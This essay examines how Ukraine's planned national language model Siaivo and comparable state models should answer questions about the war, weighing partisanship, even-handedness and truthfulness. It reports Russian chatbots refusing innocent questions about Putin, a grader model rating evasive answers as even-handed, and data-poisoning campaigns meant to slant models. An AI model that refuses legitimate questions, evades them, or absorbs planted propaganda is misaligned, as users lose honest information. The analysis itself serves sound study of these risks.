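# Neutrality, truthfulness and refusal in language models built by states at war

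## National language models in countries under attack

A national language model is a language model that a state builds, commissions or adopts for its public services. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn to predict text from a very large collection of it, and their builders then train them to answer questions. A state at war that puts its name on such a model has to decide how a government chatbot, in Kyiv for example, should answer questions about the war. It cannot easily leave that decision to engineers.

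A resident might ask a national language model who started the war and how many Ukrainian soldiers have died in it. Russia started the war by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in February 2022, though the Russian government gives a different account. The death toll is much harder to establish. Both governments have reasons to distort it, and outside estimates match neither side's figures.

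Diia, the app Ukrainians use for government services, has an AI assistant that runs on Gemini, a model the American company Google provides for free (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*, Reuters, 2026). Ukrainian officials remove personal data from each query before sending it because they "don't control those models", according to Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Kyslyi calls the arrangement interim, and the ministry is building its own model, Siaivo ("radiance").

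### The Siaivo project

The project began in June 2025, when the ministry signed a memorandum with Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. Kyivstar's parent company, VEON, announced the deal in *Kyivstar and Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine sign Cooperation Memorandum* (2025) and promised a first version by December of that year. Kyivstar hires the engineers and pays for the development. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister, told the Ukrainian news outlet NV (2025) that the preliminary cost estimate was $1–3 million and that the state would receive full rights to the model after testing. The ministry then plans to release it for anyone to download.

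A sum of that size pays for adapting another developer's model. Misha Nester, who directs digital products at Kyivstar, said in an interview for dev.ua's *A large language model from the Ministry of Digital Affairs and Kyivstar* that building one from scratch would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also said that in return for its spending, Kyivstar gains expertise it can use in commercial products, such as the customer-service bots it plans to sell to other firms.

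The state supplies text for the model. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who launched the project, listed historical material, scientific research, library collections and non-sensitive official data in *Why Does Ukraine Need Its Own LLM?*, and invited authors to donate their works. By August 2026 the team was gathering material from about 90 state bodies, research institutions, media outlets and universities, according to InternetUA's *Від «Дії» до «Мрії»* (2026). The state archives had handed over more than 10 terabytes. A committee of more than 70 specialists assesses the model on language, law and ethics, technical quality, and culture and history.

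Officials give different reasons for building a national model. Danylo Tsvok, Kyslyi's predecessor, spoke of information war, meaning organised efforts by warring states to shape what people believe at home, in enemy states and in other countries. In an interview for RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA*, he said that the enemy was poisoning the models on the market, that Ukraine needed its "own primary source of truth", and that the model should be pro-Ukrainian. He was referring to data poisoning, which means placing text where builders will use it for training, so as to change a model's behaviour. Kyslyi describes a less deliberate process. He told Шевченко (2026), in *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, that the internet holds more text in Russian than in Ukrainian, so Russian propaganda enters training collections by sheer volume.

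Another fear is losing access to foreign models. After the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off access to its most powerful models in 2026, Kyslyi told Marchandon and Lo Nostro that the episode showed AI sovereignty was a necessity. But any capable model running on Ukrainian servers would address that fear, regardless of its answers about the war, and Kyslyi treats models as a commodity whose country of origin does not matter. The fear of propaganda concerns a model's training data. Adding Ukrainian text may dilute a surplus of Russian text, but countering deliberate poisoning requires finding the poisoned text.

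### Base model, schedule and uses

In December 2025 the partners chose Gemma, Google's family of open models, which others can download, run and retrain on their own machines. VEON's *Kyivstar and Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation Select Google Gemma* (2025) did not give the version, and later reports disagree on it. In June 2026 dev.ua's *The Ukrainian language model "Syayvo" has begun to be tested* named Gemma 3, as did InternetUA in August. That same month Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM «Сяйво» у січні 2027* named Gemma 4.

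The most likely explanation is that the project involves two models. *Україна будує власний «цифровий мозок»* (Волошин, 2026) describes a small trial model of about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), after which the team would go straight to a large model based on Gemma 4. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments a model processes, would then need adapting to the new architecture. If so, the trial model uses Gemma 3 and the model released to the public will use Gemma 4.

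In June 2025 VEON said that the partners would train the model "exclusively on Ukrainian data sources". The choice of Gemma as a base undoes that promise, because Google had already trained Gemma on its own choice of data. The ministry's Ukrainian text is added to a model that already contains whatever Gemma learned about Crimea or the invasion.

The release has been delayed repeatedly. The model did not come out in December 2025 as planned. In March 2026, after 136,090 people had voted on the name in Diia, the Ministry of Digital Transformation promised a beta version for late spring (*Siaivo*, 2026). A closed test of the small model followed in June instead. Andrii Zhelezniak of Kyivstar told the business newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda that the small model served mainly to practise training, testing and tuning answers before the far more expensive large run (*«Сяйво» не зійшло за графіком*,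 "Siaivo did not rise on schedule"). Voloshyn blamed the delay on archives that were legally protected or existed only on paper, and on a shortage of engineers who had experience training large models.

The next target was mid-November 2026, but in August the new minister, Oksana Ferchuk, told Економічна правда that the ministry planned to have a test version by the end of December and to open it to the public in January 2027. In November, two months before the planned opening, the developers were still recruiting volunteers to compare machine-read text with scans of the original documents, according to InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026). As of early December 2026, the public cannot put questions to Siaivo, so officials' statements about its answers on the war describe only what they intend.

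Plans for where people will use the model are also unsettled. Tsvok told RBC-Ukraine that it would go first into Diia.AI, the assistant in the government app, and later into an AI tutor in Mriia, the state's school app. InternetUA repeated both plans in August 2026 and added a third, for tools to analyse legislation. Within a day or so, Ferchuk told Економічна правда that she did not think the model would be connected with Diia. Kyslyi expects private companies and the military to use it too.

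Nester told dev.ua that people would not choose the Ukrainian model over ChatGPT but would use a state or educational service, with the model working "under the hood". A pupil whose school assigns Mriia may not know which model is answering, and has less choice than an adult who can switch to another chatbot if they distrust the first.

### Where a builder can shape an answer

A builder has four places to influence what a model says about the war, but the builder of a national model rarely controls all four.

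In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next fragment. Nobody writes answers for it at this stage. If most of the relevant pages use the word "invasion" for the events of 2022, the model becomes more likely to produce that word, and a large share of pages using "special military operation" makes that phrase more likely instead. Google carried out this stage for Gemma. Siaivo's team adds continued pretraining, which is the same procedure on new text such as the archive scans. Its effects are broad and hard to control. Ten terabytes of state records will teach a model a lot about Ukrainian administration and vocabulary, but no one can predict exactly how they will change its answer to a question about Donbas.

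Fine-tuning shapes a model's answers much more directly. The builder trains the model on example conversations, or on people's ratings of its replies, to set its tone, the length of its answers, how readily it expresses doubt and what it declines to answer. A ministry that wanted the model to politely refuse every question about casualties could write several hundred examples of such refusals. According to dev.ua, the small Siaivo model had gone through both pretraining and fine-tuning by June 2026, and the team was calibrating its responses.

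Instructions given at run time require no training. A chatbot's operator can place hidden text before each user's message to set the model's role and the subjects it should avoid. The operator can rewrite that text in minutes, for instance after a missile strike. These instructions apply only to copies of the model that the operator runs. Once the ministry publishes Siaivo for download, a newspaper in Lviv or an office in Moscow can run it with its own instructions and fine-tune it again.

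Retrieval means looking up web pages or documents while answering and using them in the reply. It is the only one of the four that can supply this morning's news, since training text ends at an earlier date. Kyslyi, who considers retrieval important, told Шевченко that small open models already answer fairly well and will answer with the right context if someone connects them to the right sources, so he wants the state to publish more open data. The answers then depend heavily on which sources are chosen. An assistant that searches only government documents will give the government's casualty figure, while one that searches the open web may repeat whatever a hostile site posted yesterday.

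With Gemini inside Diia, Google controls the pretraining, while the ministry can write the instructions and choose the documents. With Siaivo, the ministry and Kyivstar also control continued pretraining and fine-tuning, but the model still builds on Google's original training of Gemma. A false answer about the war is therefore not enough to identify its cause, which could be Gemma's original training data, a careless fine-tuning example or a retrieved web page. Each of these needs a different fix.

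### Other builders

Ukraine already has a public language model that no ministry controls. A team of Ukrainian researchers released Lapa, an adaptation of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, according to dev.ua's *Open Ukrainian language model Lapa LLM has received a public release*. Lviv Polytechnic, whose researchers took part, presents it as a base for state services, media systems and security technology, where foreign models are of limited use or unwelcome. The university thus treats dependence on foreign models as the main threat, though the developers also filter propaganda out of the training text. Their most measurable gain is in efficiency. They replaced 80,000 of the tokenizer's 250,000 tokens with Ukrainian ones, and the model now needs one and a half times fewer tokens for the same task.

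In August 2026 the ministry's AI centre published a ranking of models by their command of Ukrainian, described in InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026). Lapa did especially well in translation, and Google's unmodified Gemma 4 was among the overall leaders. If an American model handles Ukrainian that well without modification, the linguistic case for Siaivo weakens, and more of the justification has to rest on control and content. The ranking is little help in judging content, because it covers translation, reading comprehension, exam questions, logic and instruction following, and none of its tests is aimed at answers about the war.

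Latvia is not at war, but it borders Russia and has a large Russian-speaking minority. Its best-known model, TildeOpen, belongs to Tilde, a private language-technology company in Riga. Tilde trained the model from scratch on a European supercomputer, using computing time it won in a European Commission competition. The company says that models trained mostly on English serve smaller European languages badly and leave Europe dependent on foreign suppliers. Tilde, too, filters propaganda out of its training data.

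In Taiwan, which is under military threat from China, the government's National Science and Technology Council leads work on TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine). Its engineers adapt foreign open models, starting with Meta's Llama. Most Chinese text online comes from the mainland, and the engineers worry that a model trained on it will tend to pick up Beijing's vocabulary and view of Taiwan, a concern much like Kyslyi's.

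Russia, the attacker, also has its own models, and its government makes the same argument. GigaChat belongs to Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank, and YandexGPT belongs to Yandex, the search company that Russian investors bought from its Dutch parent in 2024. Both companies work under laws that punish "discrediting" the armed forces. At Sberbank's AI conference in November 2023, Vladimir Putin said that Western models are biased and ignore or "cancel" Russian culture. Kyiv has far better grounds for complaint than Moscow. But a government on either side of a war can say that foreign models misrepresent its country, so the claim alone cannot justify any particular way for a model to answer.

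### Neutrality, truthfulness and refusal

The builder of a wartime model can choose among three broad policies: take the country's side, be even-handed between the warring sides, or follow the evidence whichever side it helps. Arguments about these policies quickly go wrong when the main terms change meaning.

Propaganda is communication designed to move an audience towards the sender's aims. It may be true, false or selective, so an accurate statement can still be propaganda. Neutrality here means treating the positions in a dispute by the same standards, without favouring one in tone or content. People often confuse this with giving each side equal room. Presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one is false balance. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements and misleading selections of facts, and stating uncertainty where it exists. A model refuses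 when it declines to answer a question or carry out a request.

The truthful answer to who started the war is that Russia did. This answer is also neutral if neutrality means holding Kyiv's and Moscow's accounts to the same standard of evidence. Giving the two accounts equal space and leaving the user to choose between them would be false balance. Refusing to answer would spare the ministry an argument, but users would look for the answer elsewhere, quite possibly on a Russian site.

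The number of dead soldiers is harder to report. A model loyal to the government could quote only the official total. That would accurately report what officials have said, but it would mislead by omission if independent estimates are higher. To be truthful, the model must also mention those estimates and say how uncertain they are. Many Ukrainians might find it harder to accept that an even-handed model must treat Kyiv's figures for Russian losses as cautiously as Moscow's figures for Ukrainian losses.

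The resident might then ask a third question, about exactly where last night's missile landed. An accurate and neutral answer would tell the crew that fired it whether they had hit their target. The case for refusal is strongest here, even though answering would be consistent with both truthfulness and neutrality. A national death toll would not give the crew that information, so a ministry that wanted the chatbot to withhold it would need some other reason.

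## The case for a model that takes its country's side

Danylo Tsvok, the ministry's former chief AI officer, gave the fullest public statement of this view in an interview with RBC-Ukraine. He called for a "pro-Ukrainian" model and a "primary source of truth", and said the model should leave no doubt about Crimea, the reasons fighting broke out in the east, or the nature of the "so-called LNR or DNR". The initials stand for the Luhansk and Donetsk "people's republics", which Russia sponsored from 2014 and declared part of its own territory in 2022.

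His colleagues have been less blunt. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the deputy minister, told NV that Ukraine needs an AI whose answers rest on "real data stored in libraries, state archives, and public institutions" rather than on whatever is on the public internet, including Russian propaganda. When Mykhailo Fedorov announced the project in March 2025, he said it would benefit national security because of what foreign models may incorporate, according to Espreso's *Ukraine announces development of its first Ukrainian-language AI model* (2025). In his own essay, Fedorov writes about keeping data on Ukrainian machines and using the model to interpret battlefield data, but says little about the content of its answers.

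"Pro-Ukrainian" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model knows Ukraine well, including its benefit rules, place names and history. It can also mean that the model defends true claims firmly, even when a user insists that the "people's republics" grew out of a purely local uprising. Or it can mean that the model favours Ukraine even when the evidence doesn't support Ukraine's position.

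Firmness and favouritism can lead models to very different answers, as an incident from November 2022 shows. A missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had no doubt that it was not Ukrainian. Within a day, the Polish president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, launched during a large Russian attack for which NATO held Russia responsible. A firm model would report that assessment and the Russian attack, while a model that favoured its country would repeat Zelensky's denial or claim that nobody knows whose missile it was.

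All of Tsvok's examples call for firmness. He also wanted answers "without bias against Ukraine", which a model with no bias in Ukraine's favour could give. The phrase "primary source of truth" is more troubling, because it gives the model authority that should belong to the evidence. A ministry that takes the phrase literally has no outside standard for correcting the model when Kyiv is wrong.

### Self-defence

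Russia is trying to take Ukrainian territory and to shape what people read about the war. *Kremlin Official Says Russian AI Must Carry State Ideology*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, mentions leaked plans by a Kremlin-linked organisation to create large numbers of fake websites and reference pages, partly to train AI systems on pro-Russian accounts. The argument is that a government that does nothing about this is hardly neutral, because it leaves its citizens with models that the attacker is already trying to influence.

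This is a good argument for a model that recognises falsehoods planted by an enemy and tells citizens plainly that they are false, but a poor argument for anything more. Self-defence justifies harming an attacker, within the limits of necessity and proportion, and the laws of war permit misinformation as a ruse. But a ruse is meant to fool the enemy's commanders, and a slanted Siaivo would mostly mislead Ukrainian pensioners, civil servants and schoolchildren.

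A supporter of slanted answers could reply that morale also affects who wins. If people knew how many soldiers had died, fewer might enlist and the country might lose. This version of the argument does support favouring the country over the evidence. But it works only if people go on believing the comforting answer when they can count the new graves in their own town, and they may not. Slanted answers also take the decision away from people who are thinking of volunteering, who have a strong claim to know the risk.

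### Knowledge of the country

Tsvok's first, more mundane reason for a national model was that foreign models handle the Ukrainian context only superficially. Roman Kyslyi, his successor, told Shevchenko that models handle the language and its context better as developers add more good Ukrainian text. Ukrainian used to count as a "low-resource" language, one with few good text collections. Kyslyi says it is now moving into the middle rank, thanks to a community of researchers who mostly volunteered in the evenings.

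A model can handle a country's topics well without taking its side or being built by its government. INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University in Bulgaria, adapted Google's Gemma to Ukrainian and called the result MamayLM. INSAIT reported that version 1.0 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in chat on specifically Ukrainian topics. For version 2.0, it added a larger model and a free public chatbot.

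Training a model on more information about its country can also make it favour that country less. Thorough training text on Ukraine would cover its procurement scandals and the abuses at its draft offices. If the ministry removed that material, the model's answers would be more favourable to the government but less informed about the country.

### A democratic mandate

Governments often take sides. A health ministry that recommends vaccination does not give equal space to people who reject it, and few people expect the Ukrainian defence ministry's website to be impartial about the invasion. Ukraine's elected government runs Diia, so perhaps it may also decide how Diia answers users. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider defends a version of this idea in *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2012), arguing that a democratic state should speak in favour of its citizens' free and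 equal status while leaving its critics free to disagree.

Siaivo has only a weak public mandate so far. In the Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Suggest a name for the Ukrainian language model* (2025), Tsvok called the model "a national project that affects millions of Ukrainians" and invited everyone to help choose its name. The ministry reports that people sent in more than 3,000 ideas, experts picked ten finalists, and Diia users chose the winner by a margin of 3,000 votes. The vote did not cover how the model should answer questions. Voters also haven't had the usual chance to judge the government's policies at the polls, because martial law prevented the parliamentary election due in 2023 and the presidential election due in 2024.

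Even a stronger mandate would have limits. It could authorise a ministry to explain and defend its policies, and to state firmly, in its own name, that Russia is the aggressor. But an election cannot determine whose missile fell on Przewodów. The government also serves people who voted against it, some of whom will ask Siaivo about the government's conduct, and a majority willing to be misled would have no right to make that choice for everyone else.

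### Partiality to fellow citizens

Most people think they owe more to their family, friends and fellow citizens than to strangers. Philosophers call this partiality. If partiality is legitimate for a citizen, it may be legitimate for a model that the citizen's state builds.

Robert Goodin's "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988) treats special duties to compatriots as a division of labour. Everyone has a claim to protection, and the world works better if each state has particular people to look after, just as a hospital works better if each doctor has particular patients. A doctor spends more time on her own patients but diagnoses them as honestly as she would anyone else. On this account, a Ukrainian model should put effort into Ukrainians' needs, such as the evacuation rules for Kharkiv region or compensation for a destroyed flat. The argument supports knowing the country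 well and being especially careful not to mislead its people.

Alasdair MacIntyre went further in his lecture "Is Patriotism a Virtue?" (1984). He argued that people learn morality within a particular community, so their loyalty to it cannot depend on approval from an impartial standpoint. A patriot must therefore exempt something about the nation from criticism, and MacIntyre admitted that this makes patriotism a permanent source of moral danger. But he exempted only the nation as a continuing project, which left patriots free to oppose their governments. Someone can be wholly committed to Ukraine's survival and still accept that a Ukrainian missile probably killed two Poles.

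David Miller comes closer to defending useful falsehoods. In *On Nationality* (1995), he argues that people may have good reason to keep some national beliefs that are not strictly true, if those beliefs support valuable relationships among them. But he also wants national identity to develop through open debate, and a school tutor that tells every pupil the same flattering story individually does not serve that debate well.

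A subtler way to be partial is to apply different standards of proof. Sarah Stroud points out in "Epistemic Partiality in Friendship" (2006) that good friends are slower to believe bad reports about each other and look harder for an innocent explanation. A pro-Ukrainian model might do the same with allegations against Ukrainian troops. Without ever stating a falsehood outright, it would find fault with every unwelcome report and accept the welcome ones.

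Simon Keller's "Patriotism as Bad Faith" (2005) explains why this is worse when the friend is a country. Keller argues that patriots believe they love their country for its real merits, but their love also gives them a motive to keep believing in those merits whatever the evidence, and they have to hide this motive from themselves. A ministry could not even use self-deception as an excuse, because someone on the team would have to write the training examples that taught the model to doubt one side's reports more than the other's.

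### Many national models

Another argument is that many national models would preserve more of the world's outlooks. If a few American companies answer most of the world's questions, their assumptions may spread everywhere. Vladimir Putin has made this argument for years. In 2023, AP reported, he called foreign dominance of the technology in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible" and objected that models trained on Western data reflect Western ethics and public policy. On 26 November 2026, he said that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests those values to millions of users and shapes their minds, according to Teliashev's *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети* (2026).

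The argument is a strong one for variety in what models know and emphasize. Ukrainian, Latvian and Taiwanese models would probably cover different things, and each could fill gaps in the others. There may now be less variety than would be expected from the number of models, because Siaivo, Lapa and MamayLM all start from Gemma.

Justifying favouritism would require treating national models like lawyers in court, each arguing for its own client so that the truth comes out. But a court has a judge who hears both lawyers, and it punishes those who lie, whereas most people will use one assistant in one app. Russia has also made ChatGPT harder to reach without formally banning it, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). If every country did this, most people would hear only one of the world's many viewpoints.

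### The role-reversal test

Putin's use of the same argument points to the main objection. Before adopting a rule for its own model, a government should apply the role-reversal test and ask whether it would accept the rule if the enemy's model followed it too.

The Kremlin is already considering such rules. On 2 December 2026 Boris Rapoport, deputy head of the presidential department that monitors social processes, told a congress of political consultants the state must understand that "the ideology it wants to promote must be in artificial intelligence". The English wording comes from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, which was relaying a report in The Moscow Times. The claim is unlikely to be a Ukrainian invention, because the Russian business daily Vedomosti ran it as a headline, *Государство должно встраивать в ИИ идеологию, которую хочет продвигать* (2026), and Meduza, an independent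 Russian outlet, also reported it.

Rapoport worried that 78% of Russians use AI and 53% of those users rely on foreign models. "Who shapes our thoughts?" he asked. He cited the Chinese model DeepSeek as an example because it openly forbids users to speak badly of the Communist Party.

Russian law already takes a similar approach. In July 2026 Putin signed a framework law on AI that recognises "sovereign" models, made only from Russian components, and "national" ones, which may include open foreign components. Both kinds must conform to traditional spiritual and moral values, according to Goncharuk's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). Siaivo would count as a national model because its base is American.

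The two governments also have similar plans for training data. On 4 December Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of Putin's administration, called for Russia to digitise its archives and cultural heritage as fast as possible to train sovereign AI (RIA Novosti, *Кириенко призвал к оцифровке объектов культурного наследия для обучения ИИ*, 2026). The Ukrainian government is scanning its archives for the same purpose. Lviv Polytechnic describes Lapa, the independent Ukrainian model, as "aligned with national values", a phrase that would also fit in the Russian law.

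China has gone further in turning values into working rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and providers to make answers more accurate. They also forbid content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider needs at least another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A company therefore cannot comply by having its model decline every political question, because the model has to answer many of them in a way that the authorities will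 accept.

Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* accuses Russia of turning AI into "an instrument for imposing state ideology and propaganda". If that is what makes Russia's policy wrong, then it is also wrong for Ukraine to follow a rule that lets each state put its preferred ideology into its model.

Other parts of the pro-Ukrainian case pass the test. Ukraine loses nothing if Sberbank's GigaChat knows Russian pension law thoroughly. It would gain a great deal if GigaChat firmly defended whatever the evidence supported, because GigaChat would then tell Russians that their country invaded Ukraine. But the rule has to be based on evidence. If it required a model to firmly defend what its government considers true, GigaChat could follow it and still deny the invasion. Russian officials also say that they are defending the truth. Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television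 channel, reported a call for domestic models to protect historical memory from distortion, in *В России призвали развивать ИИ для защиты культурного кода* (2026).

Labeling partisan models as partisan would help somewhat. Kyiv could tolerate a Kremlin chatbot labeled as a government spokesman, and a Ukrainian bot with the same label would be no worse than a press officer. But a general label does not tell users which answers are slanted, and it would be strange on a tutor in a school app.

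### Are the two sides alike?

The obvious reply is that Russia attacked and Ukraine is defending itself, so a rule that treats the two countries alike ignores the most important fact about the war.

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about soldiers. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight and must obey the same limits, whoever started the war. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), denied that they are morally equal, arguing that people who fight for an unjust cause generally do wrong even when they follow the rules. Yet he accepted that the law of war should, for now, bind both sides equally, since each will claim that justice is on its side. The same practical reason applies to models, because Moscow would also invoke a rule that let states in the right bend the facts.

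McMahan's moral point still matters. Kyiv need not give the Russian army the same help it gives its own, and a Ukrainian assistant may reasonably speak of Ukrainian losses with grief. But the fact that Ukraine was invaded is not evidence about a particular missile. Where the evidence favours Ukraine, as it does on who started the war, a truthful model's answers will reflect that without any loyalty to Ukraine. Favouritism changes the answer only where the evidence is weak or points against Ukraine.

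A second and perhaps more important difference is that Ukrainians can easily find a better answer when Siaivo's is slanted, so the slant does much less damage. They can ask ChatGPT the same question, read newspapers that attack the government and complain in public when Siaivo gets something wrong. Russians risk prosecution for "discrediting" the army. The researcher Anna Ryzhova told Meduza that GigaChat and Yandex's chatbot, Alice AI, refuse even innocent questions about Putin, including whether he is a good leader.

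The strength of the case for a model that takes its country's side depends on how free the country remains during the war. Ukraine blocked Yandex and the Russian social network VKontakte in 2017, and in 2022 its main television channels pooled their news in a single state-backed broadcast. There were serious reasons for both decisions, but each left people with fewer places to check what the government told them. Outsiders will be able to download Siaivo and test it. But DeepSeek's models can be downloaded too, and China's content rules still apply to the company's own service.

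As a free society, Ukraine has further obligations. Bornyakov told NV that the project would include safeguards against bias and follow the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which Ukraine has signed. If officials cite those commitments to distinguish Siaivo from GigaChat, Siaivo will have to be able to tell Ukrainian pupils that the missile that killed two people in Przewodów, Poland, in 2022 was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

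## The case for a model that is even-handed between the warring sides

An even-handed model would hold Ukraine and Russia to the same standards, and could still say that Russia invaded. This policy easily passes the role-reversal test, because Ukraine would welcome the same rule in Russia's GigaChat.

### The people a public model serves

Unlike a newspaper, a government app has to serve everyone. In Ukraine's last census, in 2001, 29.6% of residents named Russian as their native language. Many of them lived in Kharkiv, Odesa and Mariupol, cities that Russia has since bombed, so their language is a poor guide to their loyalties. A model that responded to questions in Russian with suspicion or lectures would insult people who have lost their homes to the Russian army. Latvia has a similar problem, since more than a third of its residents spoke mainly Russian at home in 2011.

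Citizens also disagree about the war itself. Some would trade territory for a ceasefire, while others would keep fighting until the 1991 borders are restored. Both groups pay taxes and can reasonably expect a public service to describe their position fairly.

People under occupation may need even-handed answers most. A woman in Melitopol might ask whether Ukrainian law will treat her as a collaborator if she accepts a Russian passport. She needs to know what the law punishes, and a patriotic speech could frighten her out of returning to Ukrainian-held territory. Russian soldiers search phones, so a calmly worded answer may also be safer to have on hers.

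### How readers discount a partisan source

In a 1951 experiment, Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article argued that a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students believed that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Across four topics, a net of about 23% of readers shifted towards the article's position when it was attributed to a trusted source, and about 7% when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Four weeks later the gap had closed, apparently because readers remembered the argument better than its source.

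That last result might reassure a propagandist who drops leaflets, but people see the government's name every time they use a government chatbot. The discount is also likely to be largest among the people Kyiv most needs to reach. A reader in Donetsk who has lived with Russian television since 2014 will be watching for the first sign of a slant that a reader in Lviv may not notice.

A suspicious reader may discount even-handed answers from Siaivo because of who owns it. Independent tests would do more to persuade that reader than the ministry's own assurances.

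### Governments as judges of their own conduct

On 29 August 2021 an American drone struck a car in Kabul. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike". Less than three weeks later, after journalists had reconstructed the driver's day, the Pentagon admitted that the missile had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Milley may not have lied, since officials in a war hear from their own side first and have strong reasons to believe it. Ukrainian officials are under far more pressure than Milley was, because their country's survival is at stake. If the same officials approve the examples that teach Siaivo how to discuss Ukrainian strikes, their blind spots will pass into the model. A rule of equal standards would not remove those blind spots, but it would stop officials from holding their own army to a lower standard.

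### Company and government standards

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Under its rule "Assume an objective point of view", the model should be accurate on questions of fact. Where people disagree, it should describe the significant views fairly, particularly those with reliable evidence behind them. In the post that introduced the February 2025 version, OpenAI added that its models should not steer users with an agenda.

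Objectivity is only a default, however. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists it as a user-level rule, so users and businesses building on the model can override it. A ministry could instruct an OpenAI model to speak for its government, but it could not switch off a separate, higher-ranking rule against the targeted manipulation of political views.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has similar aims. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise, and should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Here too, business customers may set other values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

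The advice to use neutral terms is hard to follow in a war. Moscow says "special military operation" and Kyiv says "invasion", but the apparent compromise, "conflict", leaves out which army crossed the border. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's "aggression". "Invasion" is both accurate and neutral here, although Moscow objects to it.

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models US federal agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means putting historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless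 the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the budget director Russell Vought (2025), gave agencies until March 2026 to write these principles into their purchasing rules. Agencies can ask a seller for the results of its bias tests and about any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. A seller that refuses to correct violations can lose the contract. The Department of Energy has since passed the guidance on to its own buyers (DOE, 2026).

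These standards grew out of American domestic politics. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as its example of dogma, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity about neutrality to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The standards are weakest in the cases closest to Siaivo. The US rules exempt national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to those systems where practicable. An agency also decides whether the rules apply to a model it builds itself. A seller may have to disclose changes made to satisfy a foreign government, but the guidance has no similar question about pressure from the US government.

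### Measuring even-handedness

Anthropic tests its models with pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as a request for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and another for one in favour of Republican policy. A second model grades the two replies on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, requires similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both replies. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two measures are whether each reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.

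The first automated run, in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs it checked. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces some of the disagreement between the two models to evasive answers that didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes graded these as even-handed because they sounded helpful and neutral.

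Even-handedness scores are now close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, gives 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, states in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that the company reported 99% for three newer models in October. The site also tested two of those models on 36 pairs of its own mirror prompts, and a judge from another developer passed them on 34 to 36 pairs.

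A high score would reveal little about how a model discusses a war. Anthropic's test focused on US politics and did not assess international disputes. OpenAI's own test of political bias leaves out web search, the main way a chatbot gets fresh war news. Both tests also concern politics in general, whereas people mostly want information. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that only about 0.01% of US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

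A more serious problem is that paired prompts reward equal effort even when the evidence is unequal. In March 2022 Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, and Moscow has claimed that Ukraine staged the scene. A tester could ask a model to argue that the killings were real and then that they were staged. The model would get full marks if both essays were equally thorough and well supported, so an honest model would fail because it could not find equally strong evidence for the second essay.

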